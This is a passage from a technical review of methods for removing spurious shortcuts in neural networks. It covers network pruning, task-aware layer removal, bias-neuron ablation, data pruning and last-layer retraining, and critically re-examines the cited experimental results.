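In the published version, Le and colleagues conclude that a fully trained network contains a subnetwork that uses only the right features. Their own breakdown of the method, on the celebrity photographs with a smaller network, supports something weaker:

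| Steps applied | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 48.5% |
| Pruning with the contrastive loss, no fine-tuning | 43.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the adaptation set, no pruning | 78.9% |
| Pruning without the contrastive loss, then fine-tuning | 41.8% |
| Pruning with the contrastive loss, then fine-tuning | 89.6% |

Removing weights did not repair the network by itself. Fine-tuning on the adaptation set produced most of the improvement, and the right mask added another 11 points. The mask does seem to matter, because fine-tuning achieved nothing after pruning without the contrastive loss. That kind of pruning may have deleted the features that fine-tuning would have strengthened, which is a risk when a network is pruned for size and checked only on the source domain. The experiment therefore shows that pruning can prepare a network for repair, but not that the network contained a subnetwork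 that was already robust without fine-tuning.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *SFP*, start earlier and prune during training. Networks tend to learn an easy cue first, so examples that contain it soon have a low loss. SFP treats examples below a loss threshold as dominated by the cue and minimises

L = L_CE + η E[f(x)]

where f(x) is the output of the network's last feature layer and E averages it over those examples. The penalty, whose strength is η, weakens the channels that respond to them.

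The researchers placed digits or objects on backgrounds that usually matched the label in training but did not systematically match it in the test. To estimate the best achievable accuracy, they also trained a network on data without the cue.

| Test data | Ordinary training | SFP | Trained without the cue | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 62.20% | 84.29% | 94.04% | 69% |
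| Objects on coloured backgrounds | 59.19% | 61.01% | 75.78% | 11% |
| Objects on photographed scenes | 27.4% | 28.41% | 45.51% | 6% |

SFP did well on the digits but made little difference on the two harder datasets, possibly because ordinary training reached almost 100% training accuracy on those. Once a network fits nearly every example, a low loss no longer distinguishes the examples that contain the cue. The mathematical argument for SFP treats the network as roughly linear and splits its features into spurious and invariant ones. It therefore assumes that the two are separable and can't be used as evidence that they are.

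### Switching off late attention in larger models

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six open language models of about 7 billion parameters, all without instruction training. They gave the models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and checked whether "dog" got a higher logit than "frog". The models were right on 45% to 58% of the negated prompts, compared with over 91% of the matching prompts without negation.

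They did respond to the word "not", since negation moved the two logits in the right direction for at least 95% of the prompt pairs, though often not far enough. The researchers suspected that some later part of the network was promoting words associated with "amphibian" regardless of the negation.

They tested this by restricting attention from a chosen layer onwards. The heads there could draw only on the current token and the first token, which carries no useful information. This is gentler than setting the heads to zero, because heads already give these two tokens most of their attention by default. Accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models:

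| Model | All attention active | Late attention off | First layer switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer for each model on the same 648 prompts they used to score it, so the gains are probably a little too high. But choosing among a few dozen closely related settings is unlikely to produce a 17-point gain by luck. Accuracy on the prompts without negation stayed close to its original level.

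In Llama-3.1, the parts that help and the parts that harm were close together but distinct. Switching off attention around layer 14 sharply lowered accuracy on negated prompts, while switching it off around layer 17 raised it. The middle layers compute the meaning of "not an amphibian", and feed-forward blocks in later layers then promote suitable answers. Pruning entire later layers would remove those blocks too. Reading the answer directly from an earlier layer, which skips everything after it, gave Llama-3.1 an accuracy of at most 53.6%.

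This is good evidence that a shortcut can be separate from the sound rule in a model of this size, but it does not yet show a repair. The best models still got almost a third of the negated prompts wrong when choosing between two words, and the experiment didn't measure what else late attention does, such as helping to write a coherent paragraph.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in at least five ways:

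| Study | Network | Cue | What they removed | What guided the choice | Were weights retrained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskar and colleagues | BERT | Word overlap | Whole attention heads | Imitating the full model | No |
| Meissner and colleagues | BERT | Word overlap, negation words | Single weights | Accuracy, with less weight on easy shortcuts | No |
| Le and colleagues | Image classifiers | Gender, background, skin patches | Single weights | Accuracy and breaking up clusters | Yes |
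| Wang and colleagues | Image classifiers | Background | Channels | Accuracy and less response to easy examples | Trained throughout |
| Zhou and colleagues | Language models of about 7 billion parameters | Associated words | All late attention | Accuracy on negated prompts | No |

The search objective matters. Meissner's team varied it while keeping the model and the type of mask the same. On PAWS non-paraphrases, the mask found with an objective that discouraged shortcuts scored 12 points higher than the one found without it. If the objective only rewards matching a flawed model's behaviour, the search will tend to preserve the model's flaws.

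Whether removing a shortcut harms generalisation probably also depends on the cue. A classifier can recognise a duck without using the water behind it. Word overlap is harder to discard, because a model can't detect that two people have swapped roles until it has matched their names. For cues like this, removing the detector would be the wrong repair even if an engineer could find it. The useful target would be the later step that infers entailment from shared words.

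That would also explain why the position of the removed part seems to matter. In BERT, the damage came from removing heads in layers 2 to 4, while the two removals that helped were in layers 8 and 10. In Llama-3.1, the harmful attention came after the layers that process negation. Early parts supply information to all later ones, so removing them is riskier. GPT-2 is a counterexample, since both helpful and harmful heads occurred in its layers 4 and 6.

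The effect of the removed part's size is harder to assess. A whole attention head may serve both the shortcut and the rule that generalises, while a mask over single weights could delete the first use and keep the second. But the finer mask can create behaviour the original model never had, so its success is weaker evidence of how that model was organised.

An experiment on a single BERT could distinguish between two of these explanations. Researchers would train masks over whole heads and masks over single weights, each once to imitate the full model and once to resist the shortcut. If the whole-head masks trained to resist the shortcut beat the full model on cue-conflicting examples from many HANS categories, and gain more there than they lose on cue-aligned examples, then BERT's two rules are more separable than the heuristic core suggests. If only the single-weight masks succeed, the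 rules probably share heads, and removing whole heads is too coarse a repair.

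## Whether a pruning choice made in one domain works in another

Even if a shortcut and a sound rule use separate parts of a network, an engineer has to find those parts using a particular set of examples. Ali and colleagues took their ten examples from the same task they used to test the pruned model. A team that has examples only from domain A can use them to repair the model for domain B only if the same parts are at fault in both. The evidence so far suggests that the faulty parts often differ, although some of the mismatch probably comes from how researchers choose the parts.

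### One bias in four kinds of request

In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) studied names that suggest a person's race, a cue that can appear in almost any domain. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct how much to offer a named seller for a product such as a car or a piano. The model generally suggested higher offers for sellers with names like Hunter Becker than for those with names like Jamal Washington.

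The researchers used 64 names that people strongly associate with white or Black Americans, and sampled 100 answers to each prompt. Their measure of bias is

bias = (average offer for Black names − average offer for white names) / s

where s is the typical spread of offers within a group. If the averages were $9,000 and $9,600 and the spread was $1,000, the bias would be −0.6. Dividing by the spread makes cars comparable with chairs. From 30 products, the researchers kept the ten with the largest gaps, where the bias averaged −0.59.

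They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by its outgoing weights and summing the results over the prompt. They then zeroed the neurons that ranked in the top 40% for Black names but not in the top 35% for white names. They scored each attention head by the largest attention weight from any later token to the name, and listed the heads in the top 40 for Black names but not in the top 5 for white names.

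To test whether a pruning choice made in one domain works in another, the researchers made the choice in three ways and tested each on the purchase prompts. The broadest version used nine prompts from other contexts. These covered the hourly cost of services such as tax preparation, the weekly hours to budget for activities such as skiing, and the share of income to save for expenses such as childcare.

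| Prompts that guided the choice | Bias after removing neurons | Bias after removing heads |
|---|---|---|
| None (unpruned model) | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| The purchase prompt used in the test | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| The nine other purchase prompts | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Nine prompts on services, activities and finance | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Removing neurons almost eliminated the bias when they were chosen and tested on matching prompts, but reduced it by only 37% when they were chosen in other contexts. Removing heads chosen in other contexts had almost no effect. The paper's introduction rounds the 37% to "about a 40% reduction" and presents it as the result of choosing neurons on financial decisions and testing on commercial transactions. However, the procedure described in the paper combined finance with services and activities, and the paper reports no result for finance alone.

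After every kind of pruning, at least 98% of the answers were still numbers within the unpruned model's range. This check rules out absurd prices, but it doesn't test the model's other abilities.

### Stored by context or fitted to the examples

Ma and colleagues infer that the model stores racial bias partly as a general concept and partly context by context. They also conclude that companies deploying a model for a specific use should bear some of the legal responsibility for its bias, because they know the context and its developer often doesn't. But the same results could arise if the method picked neurons that fit the details of its example prompts.

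The purchase prompts provide a partial test. When the researchers chose which neurons to prune using nine products and tested on the tenth, only the product changed, not the names or wording. The bias still moved from +0.07 to −0.20. Switching to other contexts moved it a further 0.17, so about 60% of the total loss came without any change of context. A model could conceivably store separate biases for pianos and cars, but overfitting seems a simpler explanation. The results for heads fit the researchers' account better, since only 0.14 of the total loss of 0.40 came from changing the product.

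The way they combined prompts could also make a shared bias look specific. For both of the broader choices, they removed only the parts that appeared on all nine lists. Suppose some neurons carry the bias in every context, and each has an 80% chance of making any one list because the scores are noisy. The chance of making all nine is

0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13

so the method would miss 87% of them. It would miss even more if the scores were noisier across contexts than across products. The paper notes that the choice from other contexts changed the fewest parts of the model, which means that the last row of the table combines a different context with a smaller intervention.

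The lists may contain many neurons that have little to do with race. Even if the two groups of names produced identical rankings, removing the top 35% from the top 40% would leave 5% of all neurons, and these would be neurons of middling importance to the prompt. Every Black name in the study also has the surname Washington and every white name has the surname Becker, so some of the chosen neurons might respond to one of those surnames and be useless for sellers with other surnames, such as Jackson.

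The lists for purchases are evidence for storage by context. They shared only 12% to 16% of their neurons with the lists for other contexts, and shared more with each other. Their overlap with other contexts was highest for services and lowest for activities. However, neurons that handle prices would produce the same pattern, because the prompts about services and purchases both ask for an amount in dollars, while those about activities ask for hours.

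A fairer comparison would remove the same number of neurons each time, choose them using one set of names and test the pruned model on another, and include random removal as a control. Without these checks, the study is good evidence that this method's pruning choices transfer poorly, but weaker evidence about how the model stores the bias.

### Choosing whole layers for a task

Layers are a much coarser target than neurons, and there are few enough of them to test one at a time. Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *TELL-TALE*, do this with a method called TALE (Task-Aware Layer Elimination), which uses between 500 and 1,500 labelled examples of the target task:

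1. Remove one layer, measure accuracy on the examples, and put the layer back. Do this for every layer.
2. Permanently remove the layer whose absence gave the highest accuracy.
3. Repeat with the layers that remain, and stop when accuracy falls more than 8% below the full model's.
4. Keep the most accurate version found along the way.

The search takes roughly one to three hours on a single data-centre processor and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. The table shows some of the results for prompts without worked examples. GSM8K-Hard is a harder selection of school mathematics problems, ARC-Challenge has multiple-choice science questions, and Lucie is an open model trained with an emphasis on French.

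| Model | Task | Accuracy before and after | Layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K-Hard | 39.0% → 59.0% | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 48.8% → 53.8% | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BoolQ | 85.4% → 85.9% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K-Hard | 43.8% → 61.8% | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 86.6% → 92.0% | 2 |
| Lucie-7B | MMLU | 13.0% → 54.0% | 8 |

Some of the largest gains probably come from better-formatted answers. Lucie's original 13% is far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model must often have failed to answer in the required format. Llama's 20-point gain on GSM8K-Hard also disappears when the prompt includes worked examples. The unpruned model then scores 60.7%, about as much as pruning had achieved without examples, and TALE finds no layer worth removing. Other gains are more robust. With examples in the prompt, pruning still raised Llama's accuracy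 from 70.0% to 83.6% on BIG-Bench, which here tests simple logical expressions.

The best layers to remove differ between tasks. In Llama, TALE removed layer 3 for GSM8K, layer 21 for MMLU, and layers 19, 20, 21, 29 and 32 for ARC-Easy, a simpler set of science questions. It chose the same layers with 500 examples as with 1,000, so sampling noise alone doesn't explain these differences. Naim and colleagues found that removing early layers could reduce accuracy on commonsense questions almost to zero, even though removing one such layer helped with mathematics.

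A pruning choice is more likely to carry over between similar tasks. Removing layer 12 from Llama improved accuracy on both GSM8K and MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems. In an early test with two language versions of the same dataset, the best layers to remove from Lucie depended on the task, not the language.

### Layer removal under a controlled shift

Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026), in *TAPIOCA*, propose that TALE helps only on inputs unlike those the model has adapted to. They first tested this on a small 12-layer transformer because they could control all of its training data. Each training prompt contained points on a line y = ax + b, with a and b between −1 and 1, and the model had to predict y at a new x.

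On new lines from the same range, TALE found no layer it could remove without raising the error. When a and b ranged from −2 to 2, removing a layer lowered the average squared error from 0.0405 to 0.0344. But removing that layer raised the error on the original range from 0.000008 to about 0.012, a nearly 1,500-fold increase.

Pruning didn't help with every shift. Up to a range of ±1.5, the full model was still the best, and for much wider ranges the pruned model remained poor. The error from always answering zero is a useful yardstick. With x between −1 and 1 and the coefficients between −σ and σ, it is

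E[y²] = E[a²]E[x²] + E[b²] = σ²/9 + σ²/3 = 4σ²/9

Ignoring the prompt gives an error of 1.8 when σ is 2 and 44.4 when σ is 10. At σ = 10, pruning lowered the model's error from about 30.7 to 28.6, which is still almost two thirds of the error from ignoring the prompt.

TALE's choice of layers was fairly consistent across the wide ranges. It removed layers 6, 10, 11 and 12 for every whole-number value of σ from 5 to 10, so a team could have chosen layers on one strongly shifted domain and used them on another. Examples from the training range would not have identified these layers, because the best choice there was to remove nothing.

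### The geometric account

Sharma and colleagues explain these results by the distances between the vectors (lists of numbers) that the model computes for different tokens. At each layer, they measured how far the final token's vector was from those of the earlier tokens. Wider coefficients made these distances grow abnormally through the network, and pruning brought them back towards their usual values. In this account, later layers work best with distances like those in training, and some layers move the distances for unfamiliar inputs further from that range.

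To check whether pruning simply makes all the distances smaller, the researchers trained another model on coefficients between 1 and 2 and tested it on coefficients between −1 and 1. This time pruning increased the distances, again towards the values seen on the training range.

They found a similar pattern in a Llama-3.1-8B model they had fine-tuned on mathematics. From about layer 14 onward, distances were larger on MMLU questions than on MATH500 problems, and removing the layers that TALE selected for MMLU reduced this difference.

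To see how one layer treats different inputs, they fitted a table of numbers W that best reproduces the layer's outputs y from its inputs x:

W = the table that minimises Σ ‖Wx − y‖²

In layer 3, this approximation lengthened a typical input by a factor of 1.2 on mathematics questions and 8.5 on questions about religion. But TALE kept layer 3 and removed layer 25, which lengthened the religion inputs by a factor of only 1.09. Extreme amplification therefore doesn't reliably predict which layers TALE removes.

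Two interventions test whether the distortion causes the errors. In one, the researchers left layer 23 in place and added the inverse of W after it, to undo roughly what the layer had done. Accuracy on MMLU's high-school mathematics questions was 36.0% with the full model, 37.8% without the layer, and 37.5% with the layer and its inverse. But undoing a layer's work should have much the same effect as removing the layer, whatever the layer does wrong. The experiment confirms that the layer's output was harmful, not that the distances were the reason. (The test has 270 questions, so the whole gain is about five answers.)

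In the control for that experiment, random rotations reduced accuracy almost to chance, even though they preserve every length and distance at the point where they act. This is a problem for the geometric account because it shows that correct distances can't be enough for correct answers, since directions matter too. Sharma and colleagues accept that their measures could miss differences along directions relevant to the task.

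In the other intervention, they multiplied a layer's contribution by a factor α instead of deleting it:

new stream = old stream + α × (layer's contribution)

As α fell from 1 to 0, accuracy on MMLU rose from 36.7% to 38.9%, with one small dip. Partial weakening helped even though every layer was still present, so the benefit doesn't depend on changing the network's structure. The result fits any explanation in which the layer's contribution is harmful, including one based on answer format.

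### What counts as in distribution

The training data of pretrained models are often unknown, so Sharma and colleagues fine-tune models themselves. They call the fine-tuning task "in distribution" and count other benchmarks as shifted. The table gives some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI.

| Model and specialism | Test | Label in the study | Accuracy before and after |
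|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, mathematics | MATH500 | In distribution | 87.5% → no layer removed |
| Llama, mathematics | MMLU mathematics | Shifted | 36.7% → 44.1% |
| Llama, mathematics | BoolQ | Shifted | 83.7% → 86.7% |
| Llama, code | MMLU college computer science | Shifted | 53.0% → 61.0% |
| GPT-OSS, mathematics | MATH500 | In distribution | 94.0% → no layer removed |
| GPT-OSS, mathematics | MMLU mathematics | Shifted | 47.0% → 54.0% |

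For Llama, the in-distribution test uses problems from the fine-tuning data. According to an appendix, that data included ten copies of each of the 500 MATH500 problems. Training passed over the data three times, so the model was trained on every test problem about 30 times. If it had partly memorised the solutions, removing almost any layer could have disrupted its recall of them.

The shifted tests are also closer to the specialism than the word "shifted" suggests. MMLU mathematics still tests mathematics, and differs mainly in having the model choose an option instead of writing out a solution. The paper's text describes it as the in-distribution test for GPT-OSS, but the results table lists it as shifted.

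Earlier results from the same group conflict with the claim that pruning helps only on shifted data. Naim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on GSM8K and then applied TALE for GSM8K, which raised accuracy from 42.7% to 50.9%. On Winogrande, where the model must work out what a pronoun refers to, the same sequence raised accuracy from 85.0% to 86.7%. Both tests are in distribution by the later paper's definition. The small transformer is better evidence for the claim, because its training range is known exactly and its test lines are new.

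None of these shifts contains a deliberately planted spurious cue. In the line-fitting task, the model fails because it has to extrapolate to larger numbers, and no feature of the prompt points to a wrong answer. The nearest thing to a shortcut is a learned bias toward small values of y. The language benchmarks might contain cues, but the study doesn't separate cue-aligned from cue-conflicting examples. *TAPIOCA* therefore provides evidence about whether pruning can help after a change of domain, but very little about whether it removes a spurious correlation.

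### Whether an attention head keeps its role

If a part of a model played the same role in every domain, engineers would not have to choose new parts to prune for each one. Quirke (2026) tested whether attention heads keep the same role across domains in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*. The study used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, and its prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times.

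Researchers often assign a head a role because removing it damages performance on a task, its activity shows which task the prompt asks for, and restoring that activity repairs the damage. Quirke added a harder test by copying a head's activity from a prompt that asked for one computation into a prompt that asked for another, to see whether this also transferred the first computation.

When Quirke copied the activity of one head in Qwen's first layer from one prompt into another, the head carried over general information about the source prompt, not addition. It had looked like a good candidate for adding times because restoring its normal activity in the original prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. Copying its activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the probability of the addition prompt's answer by a factor of about 3.4, but the probability rose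 by a factor of about 3.8 in a control where both prompts asked for the same computation.

None of the heads that reached this last test passed it. However, the full set of controls covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task. The method might also have missed a real transfer, because it could add a known task signal to a prompt that left the task open but failed to override an explicit instruction with the same signal. Quirke moved activity between prompts instead of pruning heads in a new domain, so the results are only indirect evidence about pruning. Evidence that a head does a certain job in one kind of prompt is a reason to test it in another, but doesn't show that it does the same job there.

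Roles can also move when developers retrain a model. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small language models up to 50 times each from different random starting points. They matched each head in one copy to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 (identical patterns) in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. In the deeper layers, the unstable heads also tended to matter more than the others in their layer.

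Adding weight decay, a training rule that keeps weights small, made the heads much more stable. The largest model had only 124 million parameters, and every copy was trained from scratch. Copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model would probably have more in common. Still, a list of harmful heads from one training run may be wrong for the next, even if the data and design are identical.

### Choosing without labelled target data

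The bias measure in *Breaking Down Bias* needs no correct answers, because it compares the model's answers to prompts that differ only in the name. A team with unlabelled prompts from the target domain can therefore use them to choose which neurons to remove, which is how the method worked best, and hold back some prompts and names to check the result. The same approach works for other cues that the team can swap without changing the right answer. If the team has no prompts from the target domain, removing neurons will probably reduce the bias only partly, and removing heads may not reduce it at all.

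TALE is harder to use without labels because it selects layers by accuracy. Naim and colleagues tried guiding it by how similar the model's internal activity was before and after a layer, which requires no labels. On ARC-Easy, this removed two layers and cut Llama's accuracy from 79.5% to 58.5%. Labels from the source domain aren't a safe replacement either. In the line-fitting task, using them would have kept every layer, and in the language tasks, it could have removed layers that the target task needs.

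None of these studies tested choosing which layers to remove by how closely their removal makes target inputs resemble source inputs. The distances that Sharma and colleagues measured would make this possible without labels, but the random rotations show that a model can have normal distances and still answer at chance.

A team can treat a published list of attention heads as candidates, switch off each head in the team's copy of the model, and check whether swapping the cue in target-domain prompts still changes the answers. This tests whether the head contributes to the shortcut in the target domain, but not whether removing it improves accuracy.

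Labelling a small set of examples in the new domain may be better than reusing a pruning choice from another. With 200 examples, TALE chose the same layers for Llama as with 1,000 on both MMLU and GSM8K, and four of the same five on ARC-Easy. Testing the pruned model would require further labelled examples.

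## Pruning or reweighting the training data instead of the network

A team with labelled examples can also change the training data instead of removing parts of the network. Data pruning means dropping some training examples and retraining on the rest. Engineers usually do this to save computing power, but choosing examples for that purpose can make shortcuts worse. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found in *DROP* that existing data-pruning algorithms can produce highly biased classifiers. To remove a cue, a team needs a different way of choosing which examples to drop.

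### A few examples do most of the harm

The obvious choice is to drop every example that contains the cue. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, argue that a small share of them does most of the damage, namely those whose content is hard to learn. They measure difficulty early in training as

difficulty = ‖p − y‖

where p lists the network's probabilities for the labels and y has a 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. If an example has three possible labels and the network gives the right one 90% and the others 5% each, its difficulty is about 0.12. If the right label gets 20% and the others 70% and 10%, it is about 1.07.

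In their test on text, they removed every MNLI example with a negation word, which left 191,504 examples. They then added "never" to the end of 100 contradictions, fine-tuned BERT, and tested it on entailments and neutral pairs that also ended in "never".

| Contradictions that ended in "never" | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.42% |
| The 100 easiest | 55.22% |
| The 100 hardest | 1.04% |

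So 0.17% of the contradictions were enough to make BERT fail almost completely. Mulchandani and Kim conclude that easy examples don't contribute to spurious correlations, but in this test they lowered performance by 12 points.

A simplified classifier shows why difficulty matters. Suppose the cue adds an amount w to the score for the right label, and the classifier currently gives that label probability p. The usual training loss is −log p, and its slope with respect to w is −(1 − p). The slope is −0.01 for an example with p = 0.99 and −0.6 for one with p = 0.4, so the second example raises w 60 times as strongly. Once the classifier can get the easy examples right from their content, they hardly affect w. The hard examples keep raising w until the cue alone is enough to give the right answer.

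In this experiment "never" appeared with no other label, so no training example pushed w back down. Ordinary MNLI contains some entailments with negation words, so 100 hard examples would probably do less harm there.

### Ranking examples without knowing the cue

If a cue is weak, examples that contain it are spread evenly from easy to hard. Dropping the hardest examples in each class then removes the harmful ones, even if the team doesn't know what the cue is. If the cue is strong, the network quickly learns the examples that contain it, so they look easy. The hardest examples are then mostly those without the cue, which teach the network not to rely on it. For strong cues, Mulchandani and Kim therefore use group labels, which record the right answer and the cue for every example, and drop the hardest examples only from the groups where the cue fits the answer.

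| Dataset | Type | Information about the cue | Shares removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, where only men wear glasses in training | Images | None | 10% and up | Small cuts raised accuracy on women with glasses |
| Hard ImageNet, where skis and dog sleds both appear in snow | Images | None | 4% to 20% | The network mistook fewer dog sleds for skis |
| Waterbirds | Images | Group labels | 25% to 75% | Worst group 74.8% → 90.9%, average 98.1% → 92.5% |
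| MNLI, with BERT | Text | Group labels | 20% to 33% | Worst group 65.9% → 75.9%, average 82.8% → 81.1% |

MNLI is the only text dataset, and it belongs to the strong-cue type. Almost half of its examples with negation words are in the easiest quarter of the data, and only 15% are in the hardest quarter. All the evidence that this method works without knowledge of the cue therefore comes from images. The MNLI result also required removing many more than a handful of examples. It is slightly below the 77.7% achieved by group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that gives extra training weight to the groups with the highest loss.

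The larger problem is that a team that doesn't know the cue usually won't know whether it is weak or strong either. Dropping the hardest examples could therefore reduce the model's reliance on the cue or increase it.

### Selection guided by memorisation

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, try to solve this problem by measuring the difficulty of the cue and the content separately. Their starting point is the memorisation score, which measures how much a model's success on an example depends on having trained on that example. Computing it directly is expensive, so they use a substitute, the example's average loss over the whole of training. The method has three steps:

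1. Train a deliberately biased network. After each epoch (one pass through the data), give each example the weight exp(−loss / median loss), so that the examples it already gets right count for more. These tend to be the ones where the cue works.
2. Freeze that network and train a second one, adding the logarithm of the first network's probabilities to the second one's scores. Where the cue already gives the right answer, the second network has little left to learn, so it concentrates on the content.
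3. Keep the examples with a high average loss in the first network, which are probably cue-conflicting. Fill the remaining places according to the second network's losses, taking the easiest examples if the selection is large and a spread of difficulties if it is small.

They kept 10% of the training data and trained an ordinary network on it. The table gives worst-group accuracy on their four image datasets.

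| Dataset | All the data | Random 10% | Random 10%, balanced with group labels | Memorisation-guided 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 62.2% | 92.7% | 91.9% |
| Coloured digits | 56.6% | 1.8% | 71.7% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 66.0% | 70.1% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 51.1% | 84.0% | 84.3% |

On Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B, random selection with equal groups did about as well as the method, so most of the benefit there seems to come from balance. The method's advantage is that it approximates this balance without group labels. On the other two datasets, the method did better than balance alone, although the balanced result for coloured digits varied widely between runs.

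The study also shows that dropping hard examples can reduce worst-group accuracy when the cue is strong. Keeping only the easiest 10% of Waterbirds, by the same kind of difficulty score that Mulchandani and Kim use, gave a worst-group accuracy of 39.9%, which is 22 points below random selection.

Nobody seems to have tested the memorisation-guided method on text. The method relies on networks learning the cue before the content. This is plausible when the cue is a negation word, but less certain when it is a link between sentence pattern and subject area.

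### Reweighing features in the last layer

Both kinds of data pruning require retraining the network, but an earlier result suggests that this is often unnecessary. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained an image classifier on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when they replaced the background with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds but was giving too much weight to the background.

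A classifier's last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the content feature has weight 1 and the cue feature has weight 2. On a cue-conflicting example, where the content contributes +1 and the cue −1, the score is

1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1

and the answer is wrong. If the weights were 2 and 0.5, the score would be 1.5 and the answer would be right, although the network would still compute both features.

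The procedure, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting, is as follows:

1. Train the network normally on all the training data.
2. Take a held-out set with group labels, keep everything in its smallest group, and draw equally many examples at random from each of the others.
3. Freeze the network, discard its last layer and train a new one on the balanced examples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times with different random draws, and average the weights.

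For a BERT classifier with three labels, the new layer has only 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, not counting the constants. Its training includes a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to exactly zero. This may disconnect some features from the answer entirely, so the method overlaps with pruning.

BERT was tested on text from CivilComments, a set of online comments that the model must classify as toxic or not. The spurious cue is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

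| Dataset | Worst group | Average | Worst group with group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% | 69.9% |

On MNLI, this is about a point below Mulchandani and Kim's data pruning, a difference smaller than the variation between their runs. It also lowered average accuracy slightly less.

These results offer another explanation for some successes of network pruning. If a model has the right features but weighs them badly, removing the cue's features can change the balance, but adjusting the weights on the features could have a similar effect. Reweighting is also simpler to tune. Le and colleagues, who combined pruning with fine-tuning, got the best worst-group accuracy on celebrity photographs by removing 40% to 50% of the network's weights, and both worst-group and average accuracy fell when they removed more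 than 70%. Deep feature reweighting has only one setting, the strength of the penalty.

Reweighting can't help if the network never learned the content. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that had a digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. A new last layer could reliably recover the vehicle when the digit matched it in 99% of training images, but not when the digit always matched.

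### Later tests on BERT and RoBERTa

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) examined why retraining the last layer helps by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the original training set and the held-out set. Retraining generally improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. When the two were equally balanced, ordinary training on all the data did about as well. Last-layer retraining therefore has no special advantage against shortcuts, but it lets a team balance a small held-out set instead of the large training set.

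Fully balancing the groups isn't always best. On MNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues explain this by citing an earlier finding that the best mix for MNLI has more majority examples.

Some versions of the method need no group labels for the retraining itself. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) draws the held-out set from the ordinary training distribution and gives each example a weight proportional to

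exp(−γp) / n

where p is the original model's probability for the right label, n is the number of held-out examples with that label, and γ is a constant. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.05 gets about 37 times the weight of one with p = 0.95 and the same label. This favours cue-conflicting examples, but also mislabelled ones. Retraining takes less than a minute once the team has stored the network's activations.

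A method that trains without group labels may still use them to choose its settings. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* retrains the last layer on half of the validation set and tunes the settings on the other half, which has group labels. On MNLI, Hill and colleagues found that ordinary training beat every version of last-layer retraining that balanced only the classes or did no balancing. The gain of almost nine points on MNLI therefore seems to depend on group labels.

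In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested a stronger cue. They selected Amazon reviews so that every training review with the word "book" was positive and every one with "movie" was negative. They also selected online comments so that every training comment with "people" was toxic. They then tested RoBERTa on texts that contained these words but had not been selected this way.

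| Training | Amazon reviews | Online comments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the biased data | 53.3% | 50.3% |
| New last layer, 5% of the unbiased data | 83.1% | 75.0% |
| New last layer, all the unbiased data | 88.9% | 78.0% |
| Biased data only, weights kept near their pretrained values | 91.3% | 80.9% |
| Ordinary, on the unbiased data | 95.6% | 82.2% |

A new last layer closed 70% to 87% of the gap between biased and unbiased training. Chew and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to damage inside the network. Before fine-tuning, the words RoBERTa represented most similarly to "movie" included "film" and "music", and afterwards they included "disappointing" and "flawed". A last layer can't easily separate two words if the layers below represent them almost identically. Penalising changes to the pretrained weights limited this damage and worked better than a new last layer, without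 using any unbiased data.

In *UNMASK*, retraining BERT's last layer reduced its response to the edited cues but did not improve its performance on HANS. So improvement on the groups that guided the retraining may not carry over even to another test of the same task. These later tests also covered only classifiers. A text-generating model's last layer scores every token in its vocabulary, so retraining it on one balanced task could change everything the model writes.

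### Counterfactual examples and varied phrasing

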